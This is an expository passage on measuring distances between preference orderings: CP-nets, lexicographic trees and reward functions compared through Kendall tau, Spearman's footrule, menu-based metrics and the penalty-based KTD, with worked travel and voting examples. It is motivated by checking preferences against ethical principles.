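# Measuring and approximating the distance between two preference orderings

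## Preference models and the orderings they produce

A preference ordering ranks a set of options from better to worse. A distance between two orderings measures how much they differ. It is zero when the orderings are the same and increases as they disagree about more pairs of options. This can help a group find a compromise or a matching service pair people with similar tastes. It can also be used to compare a person's preferences with a set of rules. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hiring committee that must check how far its members' preferences over candidates diverge from the priorities set by laws and guidelines on diversity.

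The task is hard because there are so many options. Anyone who books a trip or configures a computer picks a value for each of several features, and the combinations soon run into the thousands. Since nobody ranks them one by one, researchers record a preference model, a compact description that implies an ordering of all the options. The best-studied such model for conditional preferences is the conditional preference network (CP-net), a graph of features with a small table for each feature.

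Measuring preferences against ethics grew out of work on machines that take part in human decisions. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a group of people and machines could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more, imaginary member. Rossi noted in the slides *Moral Preferences* that an ethical theory, like preferences, gives a partial order over actions in each context, and suggested using one CP-net for the moral order and another for the preferences. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) took up Amartya Sen's claim that morality requires a judgement among preferences, and hence a ranking of rankings. Distance from a reference "moral CP-net" would provide that ranking, counting nearer orderings as more moral.

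In 2018 Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable proposed writing both a person's preferences and the ethical principles as CP-nets and measuring the distance between the two resulting orderings. The preferences count as close enough to the principles if the distance is within a threshold. The motive, given in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), is that the quality of a decision should depend on more than the decision maker's own preferences, for instance on whether the decision is ethical.

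Before Loreggia and colleagues, Wicker (2006) measured the distance between two CP-nets in *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets*, to match users of social networks. In their 2017 paper, Loreggia and colleagues also cite a distance from 2010, but object that it ignores rankings that follow only indirectly from the CP-nets' tables.

### Outcomes, orderings and metrics

An *outcome* is a complete option, with a value chosen for every feature. For example, a trip might have three features: transport A, which is train (a) or plane (a′); lodging B, which is hotel (b) or campsite (b′); and month C, which is June (c) or September (c′). There are eight outcomes, and abc′ is a September trip by train with a hotel stay.

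A *total order* ranks every pair of outcomes, one strictly above the other, as when a traveller lists the eight trips from best to worst. A *bucket order* also covers every pair but allows ties. If the traveller gives each trip between one and five stars, trips with the same number of stars fall in the same bucket and count as equally good. A *partial order* may leave pairs unranked. If the traveller knows only that she would take the hotel over the campsite when the rest of the trip is the same, then abc ranks above ab′c. Her preference doesn't determine how abc compares with a′bc, so those two form an *incomparable pair*. Studies of voting usually assume total orders over a handful of candidates, but Greene and colleagues point out that orderings in artificial intelligence may contain both ties and incomparable pairs.

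An incomparable pair is different from a tie. If abc′ and ab′c tie, and ab′c ranks above a′b′c, then abc′ must also rank above a′b′c. This does not follow if abc′ and ab′c are incomparable. One can always extend a partial order to a total order by ordering its incomparable pairs consistently. Each total order produced this way is a *linear extension* of the partial order.

A *metric* is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical objects, and satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The number of features on which two trips differ is a metric on trips. For example, abc and ab′c′ are at distance two, and going through a third trip never gives a smaller total. Comparing two travellers only by their favourite trip does not give a metric on orderings,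 because travellers with the same favourite would be at distance zero even if they disagreed about the other seven trips.

### How a CP-net yields an ordering

CP-nets are based on the way people tend to express preferences. In *CP-nets*, first published in a journal in 2004, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He was comparing tables alike in height, wood, price and so on, not claiming that any round table is better than any square one. Every entry in a CP-net is read this way, *ceteris paribus*, or "other things equal".

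To build the net, a person lists the features and names the parents of each one, which are the features whose values can change her preference about it. An arrow runs from each parent to the feature that depends on it. She then fills in a table for each feature, with one row for every combination of parent values. Each row gives the order in which she prefers the feature's values. A feature without parents has a table with one row. If her preference about shirt colour depends on the colours of both the jacket and the trousers, and each of these can be black or white, the shirt's table has four rows.

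Boutilier and colleagues' simplest example is a dinner with two features, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine. These three preferences directly rank the outcomes in every *swap*, a pair of outcomes that differ in the value of exactly one feature. Going from the better outcome of a swap to the worse one is a *worsening flip*. One outcome ranks above another whenever a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second.

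In the dinner example, the best outcome is fish soup with white wine. Flipping the wine gives fish soup with red, flipping the soup then gives vegetable soup with red, and flipping the wine again gives vegetable soup with white. This chain includes all four outcomes, each worse than the one before, so the three table rows determine a total order. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, so violating the parent's preference is worse than violating the child's, even though this is not written in the tables.

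A CP-net's *induced ordering*, the ordering of outcomes that it implies, has an equivalent definition that does not use flips. A total order satisfies the net if it respects every row of every table, and the total orders that do so are the net's linear extensions. The induced ordering ranks one outcome above another exactly when every linear extension does. Two outcomes are incomparable when some linear extensions rank them one way and some the other.

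Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the arrows in the net form no cycle, at least one total order satisfies it. They build this order feature by feature. The best outcome is also easy to find, by giving each feature its preferred value, parents before children. If the arrows form a cycle, the tables may or may not contradict one another, so most work on distances assumes acyclic nets.

The other restriction concerns ties inside the tables. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between train (a) and plane (a′), but prefers the hotel (b) if she goes by train and the campsite (b′) if she flies. Then ab is preferred to ab′, which ties with a′b′, which is preferred to a′b, which ties with ab, so ab would have to be preferred to itself. Ties between values of a parent are safe only if the preferences about its children do not depend on which of the tied values holds. The usual definition prevents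 the contradiction by requiring a strict order in every row.

### Three nets for the same trip

The net N1 has no arrows and unconditionally ranks a (train) above a′ (plane), b (hotel) above b′ (campsite), and c (June) above c′ (September). The net N2 differs from N1 only in A, where it ranks plane above train. The net N3 differs from N1 only in C, where it ranks September above June. Loreggia and colleagues also use N1 and N2 in their worked example.

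N1's ordering has four levels. The top level is abc, which has every feature at its preferred value. The second level, one worsening flip down, contains abc′, ab′c and a′bc, which have one fault each. The third contains ab′c′, a′bc′ and a′b′c, which have two faults each, and the bottom level is a′b′c′. One trip ranks above another only if the second has all the faults of the first and at least one more, so having fewer faults is not enough. For example, worsening flips from abc′ lead only to ab′c′ and a′bc′, and from there to a′b′c′, so abc′ does not rank above a′b′c.

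So abc′ and ab′c are incomparable. Going from the hotel in September to the campsite in June improves the month but worsens the lodging, and N1 does not specify how to trade one against the other. The trips abc′ and a′b′c are also incomparable, even though the second has two less-preferred values and the first has only one. Of the 28 pairs among the eight outcomes, N1 orders 19 and leaves 9 incomparable. It has 48 linear extensions.

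### Lexicographic trees and reward functions

A *lexicographic preference tree*, or LP-tree, removes the open pairs by adding an order of importance. The root is the most important feature, and each branch leads to the next most important one. The first feature on which two outcomes differ, going down from the root, determines which is preferred. An LP-tree that includes every feature on every branch therefore gives a total order. Both the importance of a feature and the preference about its values may depend on the branch. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a computer buyer who, for a laptop, considers colour next and prefers yellow to black. For a desktop, she prefers black, and the type of optical drive matters more to her than colour. A tree that orders the features as transport, lodging, month, with N1's preferred values, ranks the trips abc, abc′, ab′c, ab′c′, a′bc, a′bc′, a′b′c,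 a′b′c′. This is one of the 48 linear extensions of N1.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a trip gets 4 points for the train, 2 for the hotel and 1 for June, the totals run from 7 down to 0 in the same order as the tree just described. If each feature is worth 1 point instead, the result is a bucket order, with the three one-fault trips tied at 2 and the three two-fault trips tied at 1. Any two numbers are either ordered or equal, so a reward function never leaves a pair of outcomes incomparable. It also specifies the size of the gaps between outcomes, which the ordering does not include. Doubling every number changes the gaps but keeps the ordering the same.

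### Comparing orderings instead of tables

Counting the entries that differ between two CP-nets is convenient because the models are shorter than the orderings, but changes to the same number of entries can have very different effects on the orderings. In a net of m two-valued features, one row in the table of a feature with k parents determines 2^(m−1−k) swaps, because the row fixes the k parents and leaves the other m−1−k features free. With nine features, the single row of a feature without parents determines 256 swaps, while a row for a feature with five parents determines 8. A change to a row can also affect pairs that no row mentions, through chains of flips.

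Wicker measured this effect on a net of three features in a chain, where A is the parent of B and B is the parent of C. His distance adds two for each pair of outcomes that the nets rank in opposite ways and one for each pair that only one net ranks, so the maximum for the 28 pairs is 56. Reversing A's whole table gave a distance of 30 from the original net, reversing B's gave 18, and reversing C's gave 10. These changes reversed 14, 8 and 4 pairs respectively, and each left two more that only one net ranks.

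Reversing C's table changes the ordering a third as much as reversing A's, but a count of changed rows would make the distance twice as large, because C's table has two rows and A's has one. Wicker sketched a distance of this kind, which adds one unit for each added feature, each added arrow and each reversed row. He saw that it ignores the importance of features and suggested weights as a remedy, but did not develop the idea further.

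The nets N1, N2 and N3 show that the effect comes from the arrows and not from a feature's alphabetical position. None of their features has a parent, so by symmetry N2 and N3 are equally far from N1, and each reverses four swaps. Their distances from N1 differ only when the features are ranked by importance. In the LP-tree above, preferring the plane reverses 16 of the 28 pairs, and preferring September reverses 4.

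Two nets can also have different tables but produce the same ordering. For example, if we add an arrow from B to A in N1 and list the preference for the train twice, once for the hotel and once for the campsite, the net still orders the trips as before. Loreggia and colleagues exclude such redundant arrows from the start. Counting differing entries also doesn't work for comparing a CP-net, an LP-tree and a reward function, because they have no entries in common. Their orderings can still be compared, since all three models order the same outcomes.

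The price is size. With m two-valued features there are 2^m outcomes and 2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1) pairs:

| Two-valued features | Outcomes | Pairs of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 9 | 512 | 130,816 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion |

The tables grow far more slowly. Twenty features with at most five parents each need no more than 640 rows. Ranking even a single pair of outcomes in a CP-net can still be hard, because the chain of flips that would determine their order may be difficult to find.

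## Choosing a measure when both models rank every pair

Computing a distance between two total orders, such as those of two LP-trees, is easy once both lists of outcomes exist, but choosing which distance to compute is harder. Two people can disagree about many pairs that neither cares about, or about a few that matter a lot, and the common measures give these cases different weights.

### Reversed pairs and differences in position

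The *Kendall distance* is the number of pairs that two total orders rank in opposite ways. For example, one person ranks four outcomes a, b, c, d and another ranks them b, d, a, c. (The letters now stand for whole outcomes, not values of a feature.) The two people disagree about a and b, a and d, and c and d. They agree about the other three pairs, so the Kendall distance is 3 out of a possible 6.

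The Kendall tau distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours that turns one list into the other. For example, swapping a with b, then c with d, then a with d turns a, b, c, d into b, d, a, c. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, get the same number from a drawing. They write the lists on two parallel lines, connect each outcome in one list to the same outcome in the other, and count the crossings. The measure is named after Maurice Kendall, who described it in 1938, but Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use back to Cramer in 1750.

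*Spearman's footrule* adds up how far each outcome moves. In the example, a moves two places, b one, c one and d two, so the footrule is 6. Some authors halve the sum, as *Similarity of personal preferences* (Ha and Haddawy, 2003) does, so it helps to check the definition before comparing published figures. A related measure squares each move before adding, so one long move counts more than several short ones with the same total. It gives 10 here. The squared sum is never less than the square of the footrule divided by the number of outcomes, which is 9 here, and *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) tightens that bound.

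These distances mean little without a baseline. Two random rankings of four outcomes have an average Kendall distance of 3, so the two people in the example are no more alike than two random rankings are on average. For the footrule, *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* cites Diaconis and Graham's result that the average is (n² − 1)/3 for n outcomes. This average is 5 for four outcomes and 21 for the eight trips in the earlier example, where the maximum is 32.

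### What the footrule can stand in for

Diaconis and Graham also proved, in 1977, that the two measures cannot drift far apart. If K is the Kendall distance and F the footrule, then

K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

Exchanging two neighbouring outcomes moves each by one place, so it adds at most 2 to the footrule F. K exchanges are enough to turn one list into the other, which gives the upper bound of 2K. The lower bound is harder to prove. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) restates both bounds as sharp. F is exactly 2K when the lists differ by a single exchange of neighbours, and it comes close to K when one long list is the reverse of the other. For eight trips in reverse order, K is 28 and F is 32.

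The footrule therefore gives the Kendall distance to within a factor of two. This matters most when a group wants a compromise. Finding the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance from everybody's rankings is NP-hard, even with four voters, so no known method solves it quickly for long lists. As Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) recount in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, one can minimise the total footrule instead. That takes polynomial time, and the total Kendall distance of the result is at most twice the best possible. *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) gives a weighted version of the inequality between the two distances, and Dasdan (2018), in *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, gives another for lists whose items have different weights.

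Despite the inequality, the footrule and the Kendall distance can differ on which of two rankings is closer to a third. From a, b, c, d, the ranking d, b, c, a has a footrule of 6 and a Kendall distance of 5, while c, d, a, b has a footrule of 8 and a Kendall distance of 4. The first is therefore closer by the footrule and the second by the Kendall distance. The inequality guarantees that the Kendall distances come in the same order as the footrules only if one footrule is more than twice the other.

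The footrule has a more specific weakness for orderings that come from compact models, because it can be as large when two travellers disagree only about transport as when they disagree about everything. In the LP-tree for the trips, preferring the plane to the train reverses only 16 of the 28 pairs. But it moves all eight trips four places, so the footrule is 32, the same as for a complete reversal.

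### Counting reversed pairs quickly

Checking every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, but sorting gives the same count with far fewer. If the outcomes are numbered by their place in the first list, a, b, c, d become 1, 2, 3, 4, and the second list becomes 2, 4, 1, 3. Each reversed pair is then an *inversion*, a larger number that stands before a smaller one. Dartmouth's *Divide and Conquer* describes how to count inversions by adapting merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges them. The adapted method counts the inversions within each half in the same way, then adds those between the halves during the merge.

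The halves (2, 4) and (1, 3) contain no inversions. The merge first takes 1 from the right half while 2 and 4 remain in the left, which adds two inversions. It then takes 2, followed by 3 while 4 remains, which adds one more. The total is 3, as before.

Each round of merging handles every outcome once, and there are about log₂ n rounds, so counting takes about n log₂ n steps. For the 512 outcomes of nine two-valued features, this is about 4,600 steps instead of 130,816 comparisons. For 20 features, it is about 21 million instead of 550 billion. Rhodes College's *Divide and Conquer* presents the method as a way for a music site to find listeners who rank the same songs similarly.

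In 2010 Timothy Chan and Mihai Pătraşcu reduced the exact count to about n√(log n) steps and showed that an estimate within any fixed percentage of the true count takes a number of steps proportional to n. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the footrule when the lists already exist. The main obstacle is still the length of the lists, because all of these exact methods have to read them.

### The conditions behind the Kendall distance

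In 1959 John Kemeny asked which distance would follow from a few reasonable conditions, and he published the proof with Laurie Snell in 1962. Can and Storcken restate the conditions as follows:

- *Metric*: the distance meets the requirements of a metric.
- *Betweenness*: if a ranking agrees with two others wherever those two agree with each other, it lies between them, and its distances to the two add up to the distance between them.
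- *Neutrality*: renaming the outcomes changes nothing.
- *Reducibility*: deleting outcomes that both rankings place identically at the top or at the bottom changes nothing.
- *Normalization*: the smallest positive distance is 1.

On total orders, only the Kendall distance meets all five conditions. Kemeny's version also covers ties, and it counts each reversed pair as 2 so that breaking a tie can count as 1. Can and Storcken proved that reducibility follows from the other conditions.

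The central step of the proof uses betweenness to show that every exchange of neighbours adds the same distance. Suppose three neighbouring outcomes are ranked x, y, z, and we want z, y, x. One route goes through y, x, z and y, z, x, exchanging the upper pair, then the lower, then the upper again. The other goes through x, z, y and z, x, y, exchanging the lower pair, then the upper, then the lower. Since x, y, z and z, y, x disagree on every pair, every ranking on either route lies between them, so both routes must add up to the same distance. Two upper exchanges and one lower therefore add as much distance as one upper and two lower, so upper and lower exchanges must each add the same distance. The argument works at every position, so the distance between two orderings is the distance added by one exchange times the number of reversed pairs.

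A user could object to several of these conditions. Normalization only fixes the unit, so nothing is lost by dropping it and dividing the Kendall distance by the number of pairs. Ha and Haddawy interpret the result as the probability that two people disagree about a randomly chosen pair. Neutrality is wrong for anyone who thinks some outcomes deserve more attention than others. Even the metric condition is open to objection, because a voter in a one-round election might care only about first places, and comparing only those does not give a metric.

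Betweenness is the condition most worth questioning. The footrule violates it. The footrule distance from a, b, c to c, b, a is 4, but going through b, a, c gives 2 + 4 = 6. By the argument above, anyone who keeps neutrality but wants disagreements near the top to count more has to give up betweenness.

### Giving more weight to the top

Differences near the top of a ranking can matter more than lower differences. Aveni and colleagues mention web search, where users click the first result much more often than the second, and the gaps in click rates are smaller further down. Under the Kendall distance, swapping the first two results counts the same as swapping the last two. In a long list, the lower part dominates the distance because most pairs come from it. Among 512 outcomes, only about 4 per cent of the pairs include any of the ten best.

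The most direct remedy is to give each exchange of neighbouring items a weight that depends on its position, and to define the distance as the smallest total weight of any series of exchanges that turns one ordering into the other. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the top down, exchanging a and b in a, b, c, d adds 3, exchanging c and d adds 1, and the distance between a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c is 6. But the method doesn't determine the weights, and one could defend 10, 2 and 1 just as well.

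### Counting menus with different choices

The weights are better justified if they come from the choices people would make. A *menu* is a set of two or more outcomes from which a person picks one. Four outcomes make 11 menus: six pairs, four triples and the full set. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) compares two preferences by what a person with each preference would choose from every menu.

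In the ordering a, b, c, d, exchanging c and d changes the choice from only one menu, the pair of c and d, because every other menu contains a or b, which ranks above both c and d. Exchanging a and b changes the choice from all four menus that contain both. The Kendall distance is 1 in both cases. Nishimura and Ok illustrate the difference with the 2020 US presidential election, which had four tickets. Two Trump supporters who disagree about the two minor tickets cast the same vote. A Trump supporter and a Biden supporter who agree about the minor tickets cast opposite votes, yet the Kendall distance is the same for both pairs of voters.

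Their *top-difference* metric adds up, over all menus, the outcomes that only one of the two people would choose. For total orders this is simply twice the number of menus with different choices. There is no need to go through the menus one at a time. Both people choose x from a menu exactly when everything else on it is below x in both rankings. If k(x) outcomes are below x in both, there are 2^k(x) such sets, including the set that contains x alone. Subtracting all of these from the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets leaves the menus with different choices:

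(2ⁿ − 1) − Σ 2^k(x), with the sum over all outcomes x.

Consider the orderings a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c, each listed from best to worst. Let k be the number of options that both orderings rank below a given option, so k is 1 for a, 2 for b, and 0 for c and d. Both orderings choose that option from 2^k of the 15 nonempty menus. They therefore choose differently from 15 − (2 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 7 of the 11 menus that have at least two options.

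*Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* (Baldiga and Green, 2010) defines distance more generally, as the probability that two people choose differently from a randomly drawn menu. The user has to specify how likely each menu is. If every menu is a pair and all pairs are equally likely, the distance is the Kendall distance divided by the number of pairs. If the full set is always available, only the top-ranked options matter. If all menus are equally likely, the distance is the share of menus from which the two people choose differently, which is 7/11 in the example.

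Baldiga and Green also explain how betweenness fails when distance is the number of menus whose choice changes. On the way from a, b, c through b, a, c and b, c, a to c, b, a, the choice from the full set changes from a to b and then from b to c. The steps add up to 5 changed menus, although the first and last rankings differ on only 4. Distances still add up along any route that changes no menu's choice more than once. This seems a sensible replacement for betweenness, since a menu whose choice has changed twice is still only one disagreement between the first and last rankings.

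The assumption that all menus are equally likely is harder to accept, because it means that a typical menu contains about half of all outcomes. However long the list is, swapping the best two outcomes then changes the choice from about a quarter of the menus, while swapping the tenth and eleventh changes it for about one in 2,000. With 512 trips, the order below the first ten places would hardly count. Real menus are usually shorter. If a travel agency offers five trips drawn at random from the 512, swapping two adjacent trips halfway down the list still counts about an eighth as much as swapping the top two.

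*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) also uses shorter menus, counting only those with up to k outcomes. With k = 2 this is the Kendall distance. With k = 3 and four outcomes, swapping the top two changes the choice from 3 menus, and swapping the bottom two changes it from 1. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) explains that the top pair gets more weight because each outcome ranked below a pair forms another triple with it. Aveni and colleagues bring these measures into one family, with one set of weights for menu sizes and another for outcomes, and show how to compute any member in polynomial time.

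### Matching the measure to the purpose

The table compares five rankings with a, b, c, d.

| Ranking | Reversed pairs (of 6) | Footrule | Menus with different choices (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a, b, d, c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b, d, a, c | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| c, b, a, d | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| d, a, b, c | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The Kendall distance suits clustering people by taste because it needs no prices and no assumptions about menus, and we usually don't know what choices those people will face. It also works with standard clustering methods. If we write each ranking as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each pair, the Kendall distance is the number of digits in which two strings differ, which equals the squared straight-line distance between them. A film recommender built by Ha and Haddawy provides some practical evidence for the Kendall distance. It looks for users with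 similar preferences, and it gave better recommendations with a distance based on Kendall's than with the usual correlation between ratings. Ha and Haddawy did not test that distance against a menu-based measure, though.

To predict choices, it makes sense to count the menus where one person's ranking would mispredict the other's choice. This count is only as good as the assumption about which menus will occur, so a service that always shows two options at a time should use the Kendall distance, while one that shows five should count menus of five.

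Auditing a decision-maker is the hardest of the three. Suppose that a set of principles ranks the outcomes a, b, c, d, and that only d breaks a rule. One manager ranks them c, b, a, d and would choose d only if nothing else were available. Another ranks them d, a, b, c and would choose d whenever it was available. Both reverse three pairs, so the Kendall distance doesn't separate them. The menu count is worse. It is 8 for the first manager and 7 for the second, which puts the rule-breaker closer to the principles. The footrule happens to put the first manager closer, but it doesn't account for rule-breaking and would give the same result if d were an ordinary outcome.

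An audit needs a measure without neutrality. If each disagreement that involves d counts double, the Kendall distances become 3 and 6. Can and Storcken use this type of distance as their example of a measure that fails only neutrality. With the outcome weights of Aveni and colleagues, doubling the weight of d changes the top-difference distances from 16 and 14 to 16 and 21. The auditor then has to justify the weights. A pair-based measure has another advantage here, because every unit of distance corresponds to a specific pair of outcomes that the auditor can ask the manager to explain.

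## Treating ties and pairs that a model leaves unranked

The Kendall distance has no rule for a pair that only one of the two orderings ranks, and such pairs are common. *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* gives the example of catalogue searches, which produce many ties because they sort a database by fields with very few distinct values. CP-nets leave pairs incomparable even when their tables are complete. N1, the simplest net for the trips, ranks only 19 of the 28 pairs.

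How to treat a pair that a model leaves unranked depends on what the missing ranking means. The person may have an opinion about the two outcomes that nobody has asked for, or she may have thought about them and have no preference. The four usual ways to extend the Kendall distance treat the missing ranking differently.

A small example is enough to compare them. Nora ranks a, b, c from best to worst, where each letter stands for a whole outcome. Tom ranks c above a and leaves b incomparable with both. Nora and Tom rank a and c in opposite orders, and only Nora ranks the other two pairs, a with b and b with c. A pair is *one-sided* if only one of the two orderings ranks it.

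### A fixed penalty for one-sided pairs

Ronald Fagin and colleagues handled ties with a penalty p, a number between 0 and 1. *Partial rankings* (2018) gives their formula as D + p(R₁ + R₂). D is the number of reversed pairs, R₁ the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and R₂ the number tied only in the second. Loreggia and colleagues carried the penalty over to partial orders. Their distance, KTD, goes through all pairs of outcomes and adds

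- 0 if both orderings rank the pair the same way, or if neither ranks it,
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways,
- p if the pair is one-sided, with 0.5 ≤ p < 1.

For Nora and Tom the sum is 1 + 2p, which is 2 when p = 1/2. The KTD between two CP-nets is the KTD between their induced orderings. N1 and N2, which disagree only about train and plane, order 4 pairs in opposite ways and have 10 one-sided pairs. Their KTD is therefore 4 + 10p, which is 9 when p = 1/2.

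An example with two options shows why p cannot be lower than 1/2. Suppose one person ranks x above y, another ranks y above x, and a third does not rank them. The distance between the first two people is 1, and the distance from each of them to the third is p. If p is 0.4, the distance through the third person is 0.8, which is less than the direct distance, so the triangle inequality fails.

A p below 1/2 violates the triangle inequality even among CP-nets, although no CP-net leaves everything unranked. Take trips with two features, transport (train or plane) and lodging (hotel or campsite). The first traveller prefers the train and the hotel, each regardless of the other. She ranks train with hotel first and plane with campsite last, and leaves train with campsite and plane with hotel incomparable. The second traveller agrees with her except that he would rather camp if he flies, and the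 third agrees with her except that he would rather fly if he camps. The second and third travellers both have total orders, which reverse 3 pairs between them. Each of them reverses one pair with the first traveller and ranks the one pair that she leaves incomparable, so each is at distance 1 + p from her. The triangle inequality therefore requires 3 ≤ 2 + 2p, which gives p ≥ 1/2.

With a smaller penalty, the direct distance between two orderings can exceed the length of a detour through others, but only by a bounded factor as long as the penalty is above zero. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, call a measure "almost" a metric if constant multiples of some metric bound it above and below. They show that this is equivalent to a relaxed polygonal inequality, in which the direct distance is at most a constant times the length of any detour, however many stops the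 detour makes. With p = 1/4, for example, the distance is always between half and all of the distance with p = 1/2, so a direct distance is at most twice the length of a detour. With p = 0 there is no such bound, because an ordering that leaves every pair unranked is at distance zero from every other ordering.

KTD is a metric when p ≥ 1/2. Each pair has three possible states: x above y, y above x, or unranked. The triangle inequality holds among these three when 2p ≥ 1, and summing over all pairs preserves it.

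Setting p = 1/2 also gives KTD a simple interpretation. If each ordering is written as a list of ordered pairs, with the better outcome first, KTD is half the number of ordered pairs that appear in only one list. This is because a reversed pair produces two such entries and a one-sided pair produces one. Nora's list is (a, b), (b, c), (a, c), and Tom's is (c, a). All four entries appear in only one list, so KTD is 2.

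KTD has no rule for a pair that one ordering ties and the other leaves incomparable, because CP-nets with strict tables never produce ties. Comparing a CP-net with star ratings requires such a rule. One option is to list (x, y) whenever x is *at least as good* as y, so that a tie produces two entries, a strict ranking one, and an incomparable pair none. The distance for a pair is half the number of entries that appear in only one of the two lists. It is still 1 for a reversal and 1/2 for a strict ranking against a tie or an incomparable pair, but it is 1 for a tie against an incomparable pair. That may seem too much, since neither person prefers either item to the other. The triangle inequality allows any value above 0 and up to 2p for this case.

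### Conditions that single out one half

Wicker based his distance between CP-nets on conditions that Kenneth Bogart had set out for partial orders, following Kemeny and Snell. The metric condition, neutrality and normalization are the same as for total orders. The others are:

- *Betweenness*: the distances through a third ordering add up exactly when that ordering lies between the other two. For partial orders, this means that it contains every ranking the two share and no ranking that neither of them has.
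- *Change of mind*: the distance from an ordering to its reverse equals the distance from the ordering to the empty ordering, which ranks nothing, plus the distance from there to the reverse.
- *Equal additions*: adding the same new rankings to either of two orderings moves each of them equally far.

Only one distance on the set of all partial orders meets these conditions. It is the one Wicker used, which is twice KTD with p = 1/2.

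The uniqueness follows from changing Nora's ordering into Tom's one ranking at a time. We first delete the rankings that Tom doesn't share, then add the ones that only he has. These steps can always be arranged so that the relation stays transitive and is therefore a partial order after each step. Each of these partial orders lies between the two orderings, so by betweenness the lengths of the steps add up to the whole distance. Equal additions and neutrality make all steps equally long, and normalization sets their length to 1. We delete three of Nora's rankings and add one of Tom's, so the distance is 4.

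The argument does not use the change-of-mind condition, which follows from betweenness because the empty ordering lies between any ordering and its reverse. Betweenness is again the condition most open to dispute. Together with the others, it places indecision exactly halfway between two opposite opinions. Someone who thinks that failing to rank a pair is nearly as bad as ranking it wrongly can choose p = 0.9 and still have a metric, but must give up betweenness.

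The walk also passes through orderings that no CP-net can produce, since every CP-net ranks at least its swaps. The uniqueness proof applies to the set of all partial orders and does not carry over to the smaller set that CP-nets induce. For CP-nets, Bogart's conditions are therefore a good reason to choose p = 1/2, but they do not prove that p must be 1/2.

### Completing the orderings first

The other three extensions never compare a ranked pair with an unranked one. They replace each partial order by its linear extensions and then use the ordinary Kendall distance. Tom's ordering has three linear extensions, because b can go anywhere around c and a:

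| Linear extension of Tom's ordering | Pairs reversed from a, b, c | Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | a–c, b–c | 2 |
| c, b, a | a–b, a–c, b–c | 3 |
| b, c, a | a–b, a–c | 2 |

The *nearest-neighbour* distance is the smallest Kendall distance between an extension of one ordering and an extension of the other. For Nora and Tom it is 2, although they contradict each other about only one pair. Tom can't adopt Nora's ranking of both other pairs, because he would then have a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. Every extension of his ordering therefore differs from hers on at least one more pair.

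This measure suits a person who would accept any completion of her preferences. It is not a metric, however, because it can be zero between different orderings and violates the triangle inequality, as Brandenburg and colleagues note. Somebody who ranks nothing is at distance zero from both a, b, c and c, b, a, which are at distance 3 from each other. The nearest-neighbour distance between N1 and N2, found by completing both nets so that they disagree as little as possible, is 4. Treating transport as the least important feature gives this result, because the two total orders then differ only in the four swaps of train and plane.

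The *Hausdorff* distance is a worst-case measure. For each extension of either ordering, we calculate the distance to the nearest extension of the other, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these. Nora's ordering has only one extension, itself, so the Hausdorff distance is 3, the distance from her ordering to Tom's farthest extension.

When both orderings have several extensions, the Hausdorff distance can be smaller than the distance between the two extensions that are farthest apart. Suppose one person ties a and b above c, and another puts a above a tie between b and c. The extensions b, a, c of the first ordering and a, c, b of the second are at distance 2. But each is at distance 1 from the nearest extension of the other ordering, so the Hausdorff distance is 1. Unlike the nearest-neighbour distance, the Hausdorff distance is a metric.

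Ha and Haddawy instead average over extensions. They assume that each person's full ranking is equally likely to be any extension, and define the distance as the expected number of pairs on which the two full rankings disagree. For Nora and Tom this is (2 + 3 + 2)/3 = 7/3. Dividing by the three pairs gives 7/9, the probability that their full rankings disagree about a randomly chosen pair.

The average is higher than KTD with p = 1/2 because each one-sided pair has a 2/3 chance of contradicting Nora. Tom ranks c above a, so b is above a in two of his three extensions and below c in two of them. With bucket orders, a tie is equally likely to break either way, so each pair tied in only one ordering adds exactly 1/2 to the average.

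Ha and Haddawy's formal definition differs slightly from this calculation because it averages over extensions that may contain ties, and counts a tie against a strict ranking as a full disagreement. Tom's ordering has five such extensions, and the average becomes 13/5. The algorithm Ha and Haddawy propose samples only linear extensions, so its estimate approaches 7/3.

Their distance is not a metric, because a partial order is at a positive distance from itself. If another person also ranks only c above a, the average distance between that person and Tom is 8/9. Ha and Haddawy consider this desirable because we shouldn't conclude that two people's tastes are the same when we know nothing about them. This argument is convincing for their film recommender, in which users sorted films into ones they liked, found acceptable or disliked, and the system had to infer the rest. It is much less convincing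 for a CP-net that a person regards as a finished statement of her preferences. Two people with the same finished net should be at distance zero, so a fixed penalty is the better choice there.

### The work of finding the right extension

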